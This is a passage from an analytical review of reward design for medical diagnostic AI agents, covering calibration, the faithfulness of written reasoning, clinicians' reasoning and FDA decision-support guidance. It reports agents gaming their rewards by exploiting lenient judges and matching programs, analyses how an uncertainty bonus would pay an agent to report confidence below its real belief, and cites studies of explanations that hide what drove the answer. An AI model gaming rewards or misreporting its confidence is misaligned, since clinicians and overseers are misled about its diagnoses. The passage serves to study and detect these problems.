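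A better check uses something the agent was never rewarded for. Hsu and colleagues priced the tests their agent ordered at the fees US government health programmes pay. On 100 difficult cases, the trained agent spent an average of about $1,010 per patient and was right 70% of the time. The model before training spent $840 and was right 46% of the time, while OpenAI's o3-mini spent $1,160 and was right 62% of the time. Training raised spending mainly because the agent investigated for longer. But it was more accurate than o3-mini while spending 13% less, so it had not simply learned to order expensive tests until one revealed the diagnosis.

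Human review is another independent check, but what it catches depends on which cases the reviewers read. Physicians assessed *DOCTOR-R1* on a random sample of 80 dialogues, and a clinician assessed an earlier *MedAction* model, trained without reinforcement learning, on 100 random cases. Random samples are good for estimating average quality but poor for finding a rare trick. If an agent games 2% of its cases, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. A successful trick raises the reward, so reviewers are more likely to find one among the cases with the highest rewards, particularly those where the process reward is high but the diagnosis is wrong.

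### Intermediate rewards in sepsis treatment

Designers of agents that recommend treatment face the same choice between rewarding outcomes and rewarding progress. The best-known example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained an agent on the records of intensive care patients to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The agent gets 15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies. Since that result may come days after a dose, it also gets an intermediate reward for every four-hour period:

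$$r = -0.025\cdot\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{SOFA}_{t+1} = \mathrm{SOFA}_t > 0] - 0.125\,(\mathrm{SOFA}_{t+1} - \mathrm{SOFA}_t) - 2\tanh(\mathrm{Lac}_{t+1} - \mathrm{Lac}_t)$$

SOFA is a score from 0 to 24 for how badly the patient's organs are failing. Lac is the level of lactate in the blood, which tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen. The agent gains reward when either improves and loses it when either gets worse.

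The middle term is close to potential-based, but the other two are not. Without discounting, the middle term gives −0.25 and then 0.25 for a patient whose SOFA score rises from 8 to 10 and returns to 8, which cancel out. A patient who stays at 8 for the same two periods contributes −0.05, so the formula rewards deterioration and recovery slightly more than stability.

The lactate term has a larger flaw, of the same kind as the one in CASANDE's exploration reward. Because tanh flattens for large changes, one big change counts for less than two changes half its size. If lactate rises by 2 units in one period, the agent loses 1.93. If it then falls by 1 unit in each of the next two periods, the agent gains 3.05. Lactate is back where it started, but the agent has a net gain of 1.12. The rewards for survival and death differ by 30, so this gain equals the expected reward from raising the chance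 of survival by 3.7 percentage points.

This calculation shows what the formula would reward, but an agent has far less control over a patient's lactate than over its own questions. I know of no evidence that the trained agent sought such swings.

There is evidence, however, that the choice of reward affects what these agents recommend. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) retrained the same type of sepsis agent while varying the reward function, the input data, the length of the time periods and the random starting point. They found that changing these settings could alter the learned policy considerably, and they urged caution in interpreting such agents' recommendations. This is more awkward for a designer than a clear case of gaming, which can at least be recognised once someone finds it. When two reasonable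 rewards lead to different doses, it may be impossible to tell from the records alone which is better for the patient, because nobody in them was treated by the agent. Researchers have to estimate its results from patients whose doctors happened to make similar choices.

### How much these cases prove

These examples show that medical agents do find and exploit flaws in their rewards. Hsu and colleagues saw this whenever they gave credit for similarity, and Hua and colleagues saw the same additions in case after case. We can't tell from these examples how common the problem is, because designers report only the tricks they notice. They usually notice one when a transcript looks absurd or the reward rises while accuracy doesn't. A subtler trick would show neither sign, and a team that found no tricks would have little reason to say so.

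In all of the clearest cases, the agent exploited a judge or matching program that accepted the wrong thing, such as a vague disease name, a similar-sounding test or an answer in the wrong section. The agent did not manipulate its own belief in any of them to earn a reward for exploring or confirming, which is the danger that CASANDE's formulas suggest. That danger may be small, or nobody may have looked for it, since a belief shifted to earn reward is much harder to spot in a transcript than a diagnosis of metastatic lipoma.

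## Beliefs an agent reports and beliefs it acts on

A designer has to measure a belief before rewarding it, and a program can measure only the belief that the agent reports. The agent also acts on a belief, in the sense that its questions, its decision to stop and its diagnosis make sense for some probabilities and not for others. These two beliefs may differ. An agent could list five diseases for the first few turns of every consultation while asking the same questions and giving the same diagnosis as an agent that listed one. Under a reward for broad early differentials, the agent that listed five would still score higher.

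### Three places to look for a belief

How easily an agent's reported belief can differ from the one it acts on depends on where the reported belief comes from. In CASANDE, it comes from a separate classifier. The branch that chooses questions uses only a patient summary that it shares with the classifier, not the classifier's probabilities, so the early probabilities can change a great deal without changing the next question. The final diagnosis always matches the reported belief because it is the classifier's last output. The reward affects the reported belief only indirectly. It enters training as a number attached to a question, so the agent increases its reward by asking different questions rather than by adjusting its probabilities.

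A program can instead read a language model's belief from its token probabilities. Before the model writes a word or part of a word (a token), it computes a probability for everything it could write next, including the name of a disease. ΔBelief-RL, the method that Auzina and colleagues tried on Twenty Questions, measures belief this way. The model never writes the number down, so it can't learn to write one that brings more reward. But the same weights produce the probabilities and the questions, and a training update can change one without changing the other to match. Shen and colleagues keep the probabilities from shifting by reading them from a frozen model, but the belief then belongs to a different model from the one that chooses the tests.

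A differential or a confidence written in text is the easiest for a reward to change, because the words are themselves actions, and a reward that depends on them strengthens or weakens them directly. If "possibly A, B or C" gets a higher reward than "A", the agent can learn to write the longer phrase without learning anything new about the three diseases.

### Early beliefs that nobody trained

CASANDE's classifier has a problem of its own. Its training penalty is

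$$L_C = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[s_{t+1} = s_\perp]\;\mathrm{CE}(b_t, y)\,\big]$$

and the indicator is zero at every step except the last one. The classifier therefore learns only from finished interviews, while the exploration reward uses its beliefs from the first turn onwards and gives the earliest ones the most weight.

Fansi Tchango and colleagues worried that training the classifier on the full reference differential earlier would confuse it, and they say the differential is only needed at the end. But the exploration reward depends on the classifier's early beliefs.

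The agent sometimes stops early by chance, so the classifier gets some short interviews, but they are rare. An agent choosing at random among 223 questions and the option to stop would stop within its first five moves in about 2% of interviews, and a trained CASANDE asks about 20 questions. The classifier's early beliefs may therefore be badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities do not match how often the diseases occur.

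Poor calibration can affect when the agent stops asking questions, as well as the exploration reward. At every turn, the agent learns the value of stopping from how well its current belief matches the reference. If the classifier does badly after five answers, stopping there looks like a mistake, even when five answers would be enough for a good differential. The agent then keeps asking, so the classifier gets no training on five answers and doesn't improve.

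The shared encoder, the part of the network that summarises the patient for both branches, creates another feedback loop. Each update to the questioning branch can change this summary and with it the early beliefs. The classifier's own training corrects these changes only for finished interviews. The altered early beliefs change the exploration rewards, which the questioning branch learns to predict, and this learning changes the summary again. The process may settle harmlessly, but nothing in it moves the early beliefs towards the right probabilities. AARLC avoids both problems by using separate networks and training its classifier at every turn.

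At the start of an interview, CASANDE is the second-worst system at ruling out severe diseases that don't belong in the differential, more than 20 percentage points behind the best. By the end it is second-best and less than 3 points behind. The team sees the slow start as desirable caution about dangerous diseases. It may be, but a classifier trained on hardly any short interviews might also leave severe diseases on the list for no good reason.

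### When honesty earns the most

A proper scoring rule makes an honest report the most profitable one. Suppose an agent names a disease and states a probability $q$ that it is right. Under a logarithmic rule it earns $\log q$ if the disease is right and $\log(1-q)$ if it is wrong. Both are negative, so the best possible reward is zero. If the agent's real probability is 90%, it can expect

$$0.9\log q + 0.1\log(1-q)$$

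An honest report of 90% scores −0.33 on average, higher than any other report would score. Reporting 50% scores −0.69, because the agent loses too much in the nine cases out of ten when it is right. Reporting 99% scores −0.47, because the agent then scores −4.6 in the tenth case.

Now suppose the designer wants the agent to keep an open mind early on, and adds a bonus of $\beta$ times the entropy of the report, $H(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$. Setting the derivative of the total to zero shows that the best report satisfies

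$$0.9 - q = \beta\,q(1-q)\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

| Weight of the bonus, $\beta$ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best report when the real probability is 90% | 64% | 71% | 79% | 88% | 90% |

With a weight of 1, the agent earns the most by reporting a confidence 19 points below its real one. Reporting 50% earns exactly as much as reporting its real confidence, and reporting 71% earns 0.17 more than either.

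The table can also be read from left to right as the turns of a consultation. If the bonus fades over the turns, like CASANDE's exploration weight, an agent that was 90% sure from the start would report 64%, 71%, 79%, 88% and finally 90%. Its reported beliefs would look like those of a doctor who starts with an open mind and grows more certain, although the agent had learned nothing between turns.

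The final accuracy would not reveal this, because the best report stays above 50% however large the bonus, so the leading disease is the same. But the reported probability becomes less informative. With a weight of 1, a real probability of 99% is reported as 77%, only six points above the report for 90%. A doctor reading those reports could hardly tell a 1% chance of error from a 10% chance.

### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

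In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025; an earlier version lists Stangel first) trained language models with the logarithmic rule. The model first answers a question. With that answer fixed, it states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and only the confidence earns reward. The researchers prove that the policy with the highest expected reward is perfectly calibrated, apart from a small adjustment at 0 and 10, where the logarithm would otherwise be infinite.

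Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on trivia questions cut this error from 0.35 to 0.02, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. Before training, the model nearly always stated a confidence of 8 or more. On medical examination questions, which it had not trained on, the error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and accuracy rose only from 50.7% to 51.6%. After training, a randomly chosen correct medical answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 66% of the time, up from 51%, which was no better than chance.

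This is the clearest evidence that training can change a reported belief without changing the diagnosis. The change was an improvement here because the scoring rule rewards honest reporting. A reward for looking uncertain could presumably make the reported belief worse just as easily.

Holding the answer fixed also matters because the logarithmic rule rewards an agent for stating its confidence honestly, but not for answering correctly. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero receives the maximum reward, which is zero. An agent free to choose its answer could therefore name a disease that the patient obviously doesn't have, state zero confidence in it, and receive the maximum reward every time.

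### LA-CDM, where one agent reads the other's belief

The same group built this calibration method into a diagnostic system called LA-CDM, described in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025). LA-CDM divides the work between two agents that share one 7-billion-parameter language model. The hypothesis agent reads what is known about the patient, names the disease it considers most likely, and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The decision agent reads the same information plus the hypothesis and confidence, then either orders a test or gives a diagnosis.

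Training alternates between three objectives, with 100 steps on each before moving to the next:

1. The decision agent learns by reinforcement learning. It gets a fixed reward for a correct diagnosis and a fixed penalty for a wrong one, and it pays for each test in proportion to the price at the hospital that supplied the data. Ordering every test would use up the whole reward for a correct diagnosis.
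2. The hypothesis agent learns to name the right disease by imitating correct answers for whatever partial information came up in the simulated consultations.
3. The hypothesis agent learns calibrated confidence from the logarithmic reward.

In the experiments, this was much more stable than training everything at once. The second objective also guards against the trick of naming an obviously wrong disease, since it keeps pulling the hypothesis towards the right one. But because the agents share weights, each objective still affects the others.

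The data come from MIMIC-CDM, a dataset of 2,400 real hospital patients with appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) or pancreatitis. A tenth of them formed the test set. In the table, accuracy is the average over the four diseases.

| System | Accuracy | Cost of tests per patient |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained agent that reasons and orders tests | 74.9% | $1,480 |
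| LA-CDM before training | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| LA-CDM | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| LA-CDM trained without charging for tests | 82.3% | $1,428 |
| The same, without the hypothesis agent | 78.5% | $1,410 |
| A trained model that sees every result at once | 92.8% | $3,793 |

Training cut the calibration error of the hypotheses from 0.069 to 0.037 and raised their accuracy from 75.7% to 81.9%. It also seems to have made the decision agent's diagnoses agree more with the hypotheses it reads. Before training, the final diagnoses were right for only about 65% of patients, making them less accurate than the hypotheses. After training, the final diagnoses were right for about 84%. The accuracies of the hypotheses and diagnoses are not strictly comparable, because the hypotheses probably include ones from early in the consultation and some untrained consultations may have ended without a valid diagnosis. But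 they suggest that the untrained decision agent often ignored or overruled a better hypothesis.

The benefit of the hypothesis agent itself is less certain. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points, or roughly six of the 240 test patients. That comparison also removes the hypothesis and the confidence together, so it can't show whether the decision agent uses the confidence. One published failure suggests that it may. In a patient with cholecystitis, the hypothesis agent quickly became very confident of a wrong disease, and the decision agent gave a diagnosis too early and without a reason. The researchers think the overconfident hypothesis probably caused this.

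If the decision agent does rely on the number, a bonus for early uncertainty would mean that a diagnosis that was really 90% certain would reach the agent as 71% certain. The agent would probably then order another test, such as a CT scan, which costs $1,306 at this hospital.

These results all come from replaying old records, so the agent can learn to skip tests the doctors ordered but not to find better ones. Keeping the agent's beliefs calibrated is also far easier with four diseases than with the hundreds an emergency department sees.

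### Learning the form of a differential

Hsu and colleagues found that a model can learn to write a good-looking differential without getting better at diagnosis. Before using reinforcement learning, they trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model to imitate examples, starting with idealised ones. To create these, a language model rewrote published case reports as step-by-step consultations in which every test gave an informative result and the differential narrowed smoothly to the right disease.

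A model trained on these examples alone was no more accurate, and no better at choosing tests, than the original model instructed to work in the same format. It had learned to set out its differential, main uncertainty and next tests very well, but its outputs showed that it did no better because it got stuck as soon as a consultation departed from the ideal path, for example when a test was unavailable.

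The researchers got better results from consultations in which stronger models had to work through the cases themselves, with missing tests, inconclusive results and changes of direction. After training on a filtered set of these, the model's accuracy on MedR-Bench rose from 51% to 74%. Mixing 10% free-format examples into the idealised ones also improved both accuracy and the choice of tests. Apparently the strict format had discouraged the model from correcting itself and considering other possibilities.

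Early gains in a reward for clinician-like reasoning may show only that the agent has learned the format, which is easier than learning to choose or interpret tests. If a program calculates the reward from the written differential, the reward can start rising before the agent has learned to do either.

### Whether the written reasoning drives the answer

Several recent studies examine whether the reasoning that medical language models write is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lists faithfulness as the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. The review argues that faithfulness has to be scored separately because an explanation can be complete and correct without having caused the answer.

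Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three commercial models 100 medical exam questions, sometimes with a misleading hint stating that a particular wrong option was correct. With the hint, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time, so the explanations usually left out what had decided the answer. However, the hints were blunt, and models trained to follow instructions may treat them as instructions.

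Their other main result is harder to interpret. They asked each model to quote the part of the question behind each step of its reasoning, then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues think this probably means that much of the reasoning is an afterthought, but a perfect reasoner would often keep its answer too, because medical evidence overlaps. For the chest pain patient, all four findings changed the probabilities, but only removing the pain in the right arm changes the most likely disease, which becomes respiratory disease.

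They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. But 86 to 92 of the 100 questions were answered correctly before the deletions, so the correction rate is based on at most 14 questions. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points after the deletions.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited examination questions to say that a symptom was absent, an acute disease was chronic, or the patient's age or sex was different. In 72.9% of cases, the model's reasoning did not mention the change and its answer stayed the same. For example, when asked which drug prevents chronic mountain sickness, one model reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the drug for that.

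Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them, so keeping the same answer is not itself a fault. The reasoning's failure to mention the edits is more troubling. A model might take in a change without mentioning it, but two further tests also suggest that the written reasoning has little effect on the answer. Accuracy barely changed when the reasoning was cut short or corrupted before the model answered, or when the model was asked to answer without reasoning.

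Xu and colleagues call such text decorative, meaning it does not drive the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful text, which also misdescribes what drove the answer. Their evidence on the reasoning itself comes from 11 open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Two of these, specially trained to reason at length, ignored 80% and 51% of the edits, so longer reasoning did not reliably solve the problem.

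Stronger models' explanations aren't necessarily more faithful. On medical examination questions, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) gave the older GPT-3.5's explanations a moderate faithfulness score of 0.50 (uncertainty range 0.18 to 0.77). It found the explanations of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet less faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that correct answers often have less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. One reason could be that a model can answer an easy question without using the reasoning it writes.

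These studies used examination questions that supply all the facts at once, so their percentages may not apply to consultations. In *MedAction*, for instance, the model sees its reasoning from the last two turns when it chooses the next test, so a written differential could have more influence there than in a single answer. Still, the studies provide no reason to assume that rewarding a better explanation also rewards the process that produces the diagnosis.

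### Telling the two beliefs apart

The simplest test is to stop the agent early and force a diagnosis. For example, an agent might report a 50% probability for its leading disease after asking three questions in each of 100 consultations. If its forced diagnosis is right in about 50 of them, the report was honest. If it is right in 90, the agent's evidence justified far more confidence than it reported. Comparing it with an agent trained without the reward for exploring would show whether the reward caused the gap or the agent would have been underconfident anyway.

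This test is less informative for CASANDE, because its forced diagnosis would come from the same classifier as its reported belief. A researcher could instead train a new classifier on partial interviews and check how much better it predicts the disease than CASANDE's classifier does from the same answers.

A designer can also end some training consultations at random and score the latest report with a proper scoring rule. The chance of stopping has to be large compared with the weight of any bonus for uncertainty. If a consultation has a 10% chance of ending at a given turn, a bonus with a weight of just 0.1 changes the best report as much as a weight of 1 does when every report is scored, and the best report for a 90% belief is again 71%.

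Another approach is to check whether the next question fits the stated differential. A program can take the reported probabilities at face value and calculate how much each available question is expected to reduce uncertainty. Suppose an agent reports that appendicitis and pancreatitis are equally likely, then orders a test that gives the same result in both. Either it is choosing badly or it is acting on some other belief. Hsu and colleagues found that existing models frequently ordered tests with no clear connection to their stated hypotheses. LA-CDM does better on a rough version of this check. It most often chose ultrasound when it suspected cholecystitis (64.9% of cases) and CT when it suspected appendicitis (85.1%), both in line with medical guidelines.

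A mismatch doesn't always mean the report is false, because a reward for finding symptoms, like CASANDE's, can also lead an agent to ask questions that don't separate the diseases on its list.

Hsu and colleagues automated a related check that runs in the opposite direction. For each disease that entered or left the differential since the last turn, they count the links in a medical knowledge graph to the nearest test the agent had just ordered. If the average is more than three links, they remove the turn that ordered those tests from the training examples. This catches differentials that change for no apparent reason, but an agent that never changes its differential can't fail the check. The limit is also rather arbitrary, since correct examples from one of their teacher models averaged 3.3 links.

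The most direct test is to change the reported belief and see whether the agent's behavior changes. LA-CDM suits this test because its decision agent reads the confidence as part of its input. A researcher could show it the same patient and the same hypothesis twice, once with a confidence of 5 and once with 9. If it orders the same tests both times, the confidence isn't affecting its choice, even if it is well calibrated. With an agent that writes its own differential, the researcher could delete a disease from the list before the next turn and see whether the agent still tests for it.

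## Whether clinicians' reasoning is the right thing to reward

Even a reward that no agent could game would be a mistake if it encouraged the wrong behaviour. The case for encouraging doctor-like reasoning has four premises:

1. Experts explore several diseases first and confirm their diagnosis later.
2. Reasoning in this order improves diagnosis.
3. Clinicians trust systems that reason this way, and can check their work.
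4. Patients get better care as a result.

A designer may not need all four. One who only wants accuracy needs the second, and one who wants doctors to accept the system needs the third. Fansi Tchango and colleagues rely mostly on the first and third. They argue that doctors will trust a system only if they understand how the evidence led to its predictions, and that the system should therefore imitate doctors' reasoning. But a doctor can understand an argument without having reasoned in the same order, just as most doctors can follow a radiologist's report without knowing where the radiologist looked first.

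### What experts share with students

The research behind the first premise began in the early 1970s at Michigan State University and McMaster University. It found that clinicians formed several hypotheses within minutes of meeting a patient. Experts had better hypotheses than students, but *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) reports that they did not form more of them or form them faster. The accuracy of the early hypotheses strongly predicted the final diagnosis.

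The clinicians had particular diseases in mind almost from the start and asked questions to test those possibilities. CASANDE's exploration reward encourages a somewhat different pattern, with large changes of belief over the first several turns.

Clinicians who did well on one case did not reliably do well on the next. Norman gives typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between performance on different cases. These low correlations suggest that experts' accuracy depends more on knowledge of the particular disease than on a general procedure, since experts who had mastered such a procedure should do well on most cases.

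Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, conclude that experienced physicians probably test hypotheses only when a case is difficult, and otherwise recognise a pattern. Recognition can be so fast that radiologists detected abnormalities in medical images with about 70% accuracy after seeing them for a fifth of a second, according to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*. Some researchers doubted that even doctors' early hypotheses were really hypotheses. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* quotes Christine McGuire's 1985 objection that a diagnosis which occurs to a doctor within moments looks more like pattern-matching.

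Norman describes a study in which experts and novices both used three approaches: testing hypotheses, recognising patterns from experience, and working through a mental decision tree that starts from the patient's complaint. Pattern recognition and decision trees were more strongly associated with accuracy than hypothesis testing was. This doesn't prove that they work better, because doctors who recognise a disease at once probably also know more about it.

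The two-phase method might still be worth teaching to beginners, including an untrained agent. The closest human equivalent of CASANDE's reward is the serial-cue approach, in which a teacher reveals a case step by step, and at each step the students state their hypotheses and say what information they need next. Two studies found that this exercise made no difference to students' diagnostic accuracy, and a third found a slight advantage over another teaching method. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reports that courses on reasoning as a process have had little or no effect on diagnostic performance whenever researchers measured it. Teaching students which features distinguish similar diseases looked much more promising.

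The two-phase account roughly describes how both experts and students handle hard cases, although its neat move from exploring to confirming is an idealisation. The account leaves out most of what makes experts good, so an agent that learned only this pattern would learn only the part of expert reasoning that students already have.

A better argument for rewarding exploration is that doctors do too little of it. Elstein and Schwarz warn that the right answer to a complex case is often missing from the first set of hypotheses, and that a clinician can quickly commit to one of them and find it hard to rethink the problem. A designer who rewards exploration for this reason is trying to correct a human weakness, so the reward should be judged by whether it reduces such errors, not by how closely it matches doctors' behaviour.

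### Clinicians' probabilities

Rewards like CASANDE's depend on probabilities, so it matters how well clinicians estimate them. Elstein and Schwarz suspect that only a minority of clinicians use Bayes' rule in daily practice, and they describe several ways informal estimates go wrong.

One error is to judge a disease by how closely the patient resembles a typical case, ignoring how common the disease is. Another, called conservatism, is to change one's mind less than the evidence justifies. For the chest pain patient, Bayes' rule raised the probability of acute coronary syndrome from 5% to 28%. A doctor who started by treating all four diseases as equally likely would finish at about 67%, while one who started from the right figure but moved only half as far in log-odds as the evidence required would finish at about 13%.

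Doctors also tend to overestimate the probability of serious but treatable diseases because they would hate to miss one. This caution is sensible, but it should affect the decision about what to do rather than the probability estimate. A designer can keep the agent's probabilities accurate and raise the penalty for decisions that miss a heart attack.

Two of the other errors have direct counterparts in the rewards. Elstein and Schwarz report that clinicians give too much weight to positive findings and too little to negative ones. A reward for each symptom found, like those in REFUEL and CASANDE, encourages the same habit. They also report that information presented late in a case influences the final opinion more than information presented early. The order of the chest pain patient's answers should not affect the final belief.

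Elstein and Schwarz stress that nobody has established how common these errors are, and that expert reasoning is very likely to be right in most cases. But an agent's probabilities should match how often the diseases occur, and matching a clinician's informal estimates would not guarantee that.

### Models that answer too soon

The second premise, that the order improves diagnosis, is easier to test on language models than on doctors, because researchers can control exactly what information a model receives. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test called MINT from 1,035 multiple-choice cases. They split each case into pieces of evidence and gave 11 language models one piece per turn.

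In one condition, the models saw the question and the possible answers first. They had instructions to wait until they had enough information, but they could answer at any turn and change their answer later. In the other, they saw the question only at the end. The table gives results in per cent for five of the models on the 600 MedQA examination cases.

| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question first: no final answer | Question last |
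|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 21.7 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 0.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 0.2 | 86.0 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3 | 36.2 | 29.8 | 27.2 | 50.2 |

More than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns. When the question came last, accuracy across all models and datasets was on average 20.1 percentage points higher than for these first answers. It was only 4.1 points lower than when the models saw the whole case at once. Fang and colleagues conclude that the models can diagnose well but commit to an answer too early.

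The comparison exaggerates the harm, because a first answer usually rests on less evidence than a last one. A better test of whether committing early does lasting harm is to compare the final answer with the answer given when the question came last, since the model has seen all the evidence in both cases. GPT-5-mini scored almost the same in the two conditions. It changed a wrong first answer to a right one in 20.0% of cases, and a right one to a wrong one in only 1.7%. Med42's final answers scored about 11 points lower when the question came first, and Qwen's about 20 points lower. The largest improvement that Fang and colleagues report from deferring the question, 62.6 points, comes from Med42, which answered before reading anything about the patient in 99.9% of cases.

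For the stronger models, then, an early answer does harm mainly if someone acts on it or the agent stops there, which is still a real danger for agents that choose when to stop. However, an agent that waits may never answer. Claude gave the most accurate first answers of the five models, but it gave no final answer in 21.7% of cases. The accuracy figures must exclude those cases, because Claude's final accuracy and its share of unanswered cases add up to more than 100%. If unanswered cases count as failures, Claude was right in about 73% of all cases, compared with 94% for GPT-5-mini.

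The right time to answer also depended on the evidence. In cases with laboratory results, Fang and colleagues varied when those results appeared in a ten-turn sequence. When they appeared at turn 2, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at that turn in 88.0% of cases where the diagnosis depends on laboratory evidence, and in 45.5% of the others. Answering early reduced accuracy less in the first group, where the result was often central to the diagnosis. A timetable based on turn numbers, like CASANDE's, would treat the two groups alike.

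MINT supports waiting for enough evidence, but it offers little insight into exploring, because the models received the evidence in a fixed order and never had to choose which question to ask.

### When to start testing hypotheses

In *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026), the agent chose its own questions. A simulated patient answered them from the description of a real case or an exam case. After each answer, the agent listed three possible diagnoses and its confidence in each. It stopped once its confidence in one reached 95%, or after 20 turns. The researchers used 4,421 cases and an older language model, GPT-4o.

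In the simplest version, the part of the agent that asked questions didn't see the list of candidate diagnoses, and the agent got 47.1% of diagnoses right. Asking for the patient's age and sex first and telling the agent how many questions it had left raised this to 51.7%. The researchers then showed the questioning part the candidates and told it to ask questions that would distinguish between them. They varied only the turn when this began.

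| Start of hypothesis-driven questions | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Never | 51.7% |
| Turn 2 | 34.7% |
| Turn 5 | 50.4% |
| Turn 10 | 52.8% |

Starting at turn 2 lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points, while starting at turn 10 raised it by about one. With the turn 10 start, accuracy rose on four of the five sets of cases but fell from 63.3% to 61.1% on the fifth. Sanghvi and colleagues tried no start later than turn 10, so a later one might have been better.

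This is the best evidence for exploring before confirming, but it is hard to reconcile with the first premise. The version that began at turn 2 did worst, although it most resembled the clinicians in the early studies, who formed hypotheses within minutes and used them to choose their questions. Sanghvi and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which weak early hypotheses distort the questions that follow. Experts may be able to start early because their first hypotheses are good. If so, the more reliable an agent's early hypotheses are, the sooner it can narrow its search.

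Another of their experiments shows how seeking confirmation can reduce accuracy. They added a component that identified missing evidence and suggested what to ask next. The patient answered "I don't know" much less often, so the agent was getting more information, but accuracy fell from 52.8% to 50.6%. The component tended to seek evidence for the leading diagnosis, even when that diagnosis was wrong. CASANDE's confirmation reward is partly protected against this because it depends on the reference differential, not on the agent's own leading diagnosis.

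The same component helped as part of the full system, which also included a summariser, a panel of simulated specialists and a medical knowledge graph. The full system reached 57.4% accuracy, compared with 55.5% without the component. Testing a clinician-like step on its own can therefore be misleading, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the experiments that removed CASANDE's rewards one at a time.

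Neither MINT nor *MeDxAgent* involved training with rewards. Both show that timing affects accuracy when researchers control the timing through instructions or the order of the evidence. An agent rewarded for good timing might learn something else, such as hiding its early opinion. Sanghvi and colleagues say they use comparisons with clinicians to motivate their design, not to claim that the system reasons like a physician.

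### Trust is useful only with good judgement

The third premise combines two claims, that clinicians will trust a doctor-like system and that they will be able to check it. More trust is not always better. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes automation bias, in which clinicians who rely too heavily on a computer become less likely to review their first impressions. It cites research on people who read electrocardiograms alongside an automated diagnosis.

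A simple model shows when trust helps. Suppose a system is right in a share $a$ of cases and a doctor working alone is right in a share $d$. The doctor follows the system in a share $c$ of cases, without being able to tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. The share of patients who get the right diagnosis is

$$c\,a + (1-c)\,d = d + c\,(a-d)$$

If the doctor is right 70% of the time and the system 80%, raising the doctor's trust in the system, $c$, from 50% to 90% improves overall accuracy from 75% to 79%. If the system is right only 60% of the time, the same increase in trust lowers accuracy from 65% to 61%.

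Being able to check the system helps a doctor much more than trusting it does. If a doctor accepted every correct suggestion from a system that is right in 80% of cases, rejected every wrong one, and made the right diagnosis in 70% of the rejected cases, 94% of the final diagnoses would be correct. No real doctor could check this perfectly, so the actual figure would be lower.

A trial of the third premise would therefore need to include wrong suggestions. Researchers could give doctors a mix of right and wrong diagnoses, show half the doctors the reasoning in a doctor-like order, and compare how many right and wrong diagnoses each group accepts. If that order made doctors accept more of both, it would have increased trust without making the system easier to check. This could easily happen, since a language model's written reasoning often has little influence on its answer.

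Fansi Tchango and colleagues had one physician rate the quality of the interviews, but they did not test whether doctors can spot the system's mistakes. Their evidence gives even less support to the fourth premise, better care, because synthetic patients have no treatment and no outcome.

### What US guidance requires

In the United States, the ability to check a system also has legal consequences. Since 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its interpretation of the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

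The FDA regulates clinical decision support software as a device unless it meets four criteria, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The fourth, as quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, is that the software must let health professionals "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't primarily rely on it to make a diagnosis or choose a treatment.

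According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, reviewable software states its purpose and intended users, describes its inputs and the quality of its data, and explains its methods, validation and limitations in plain language. Its outputs also include enough about the patient for a clinician to review the recommendation. The summary does not require software to ask questions in the order a doctor would. An agent that asks them in an unusual order could still meet the requirement by listing the findings for and against its diagnosis. It could also fail despite interviewing exactly as a doctor would, if it left out how well the system performed in validation.

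Showing a differential is also less important under the new guidance. Software previously had to offer a list of recommendations to stay outside device regulation. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA will no longer enforce device requirements against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, if it meets the other criteria.

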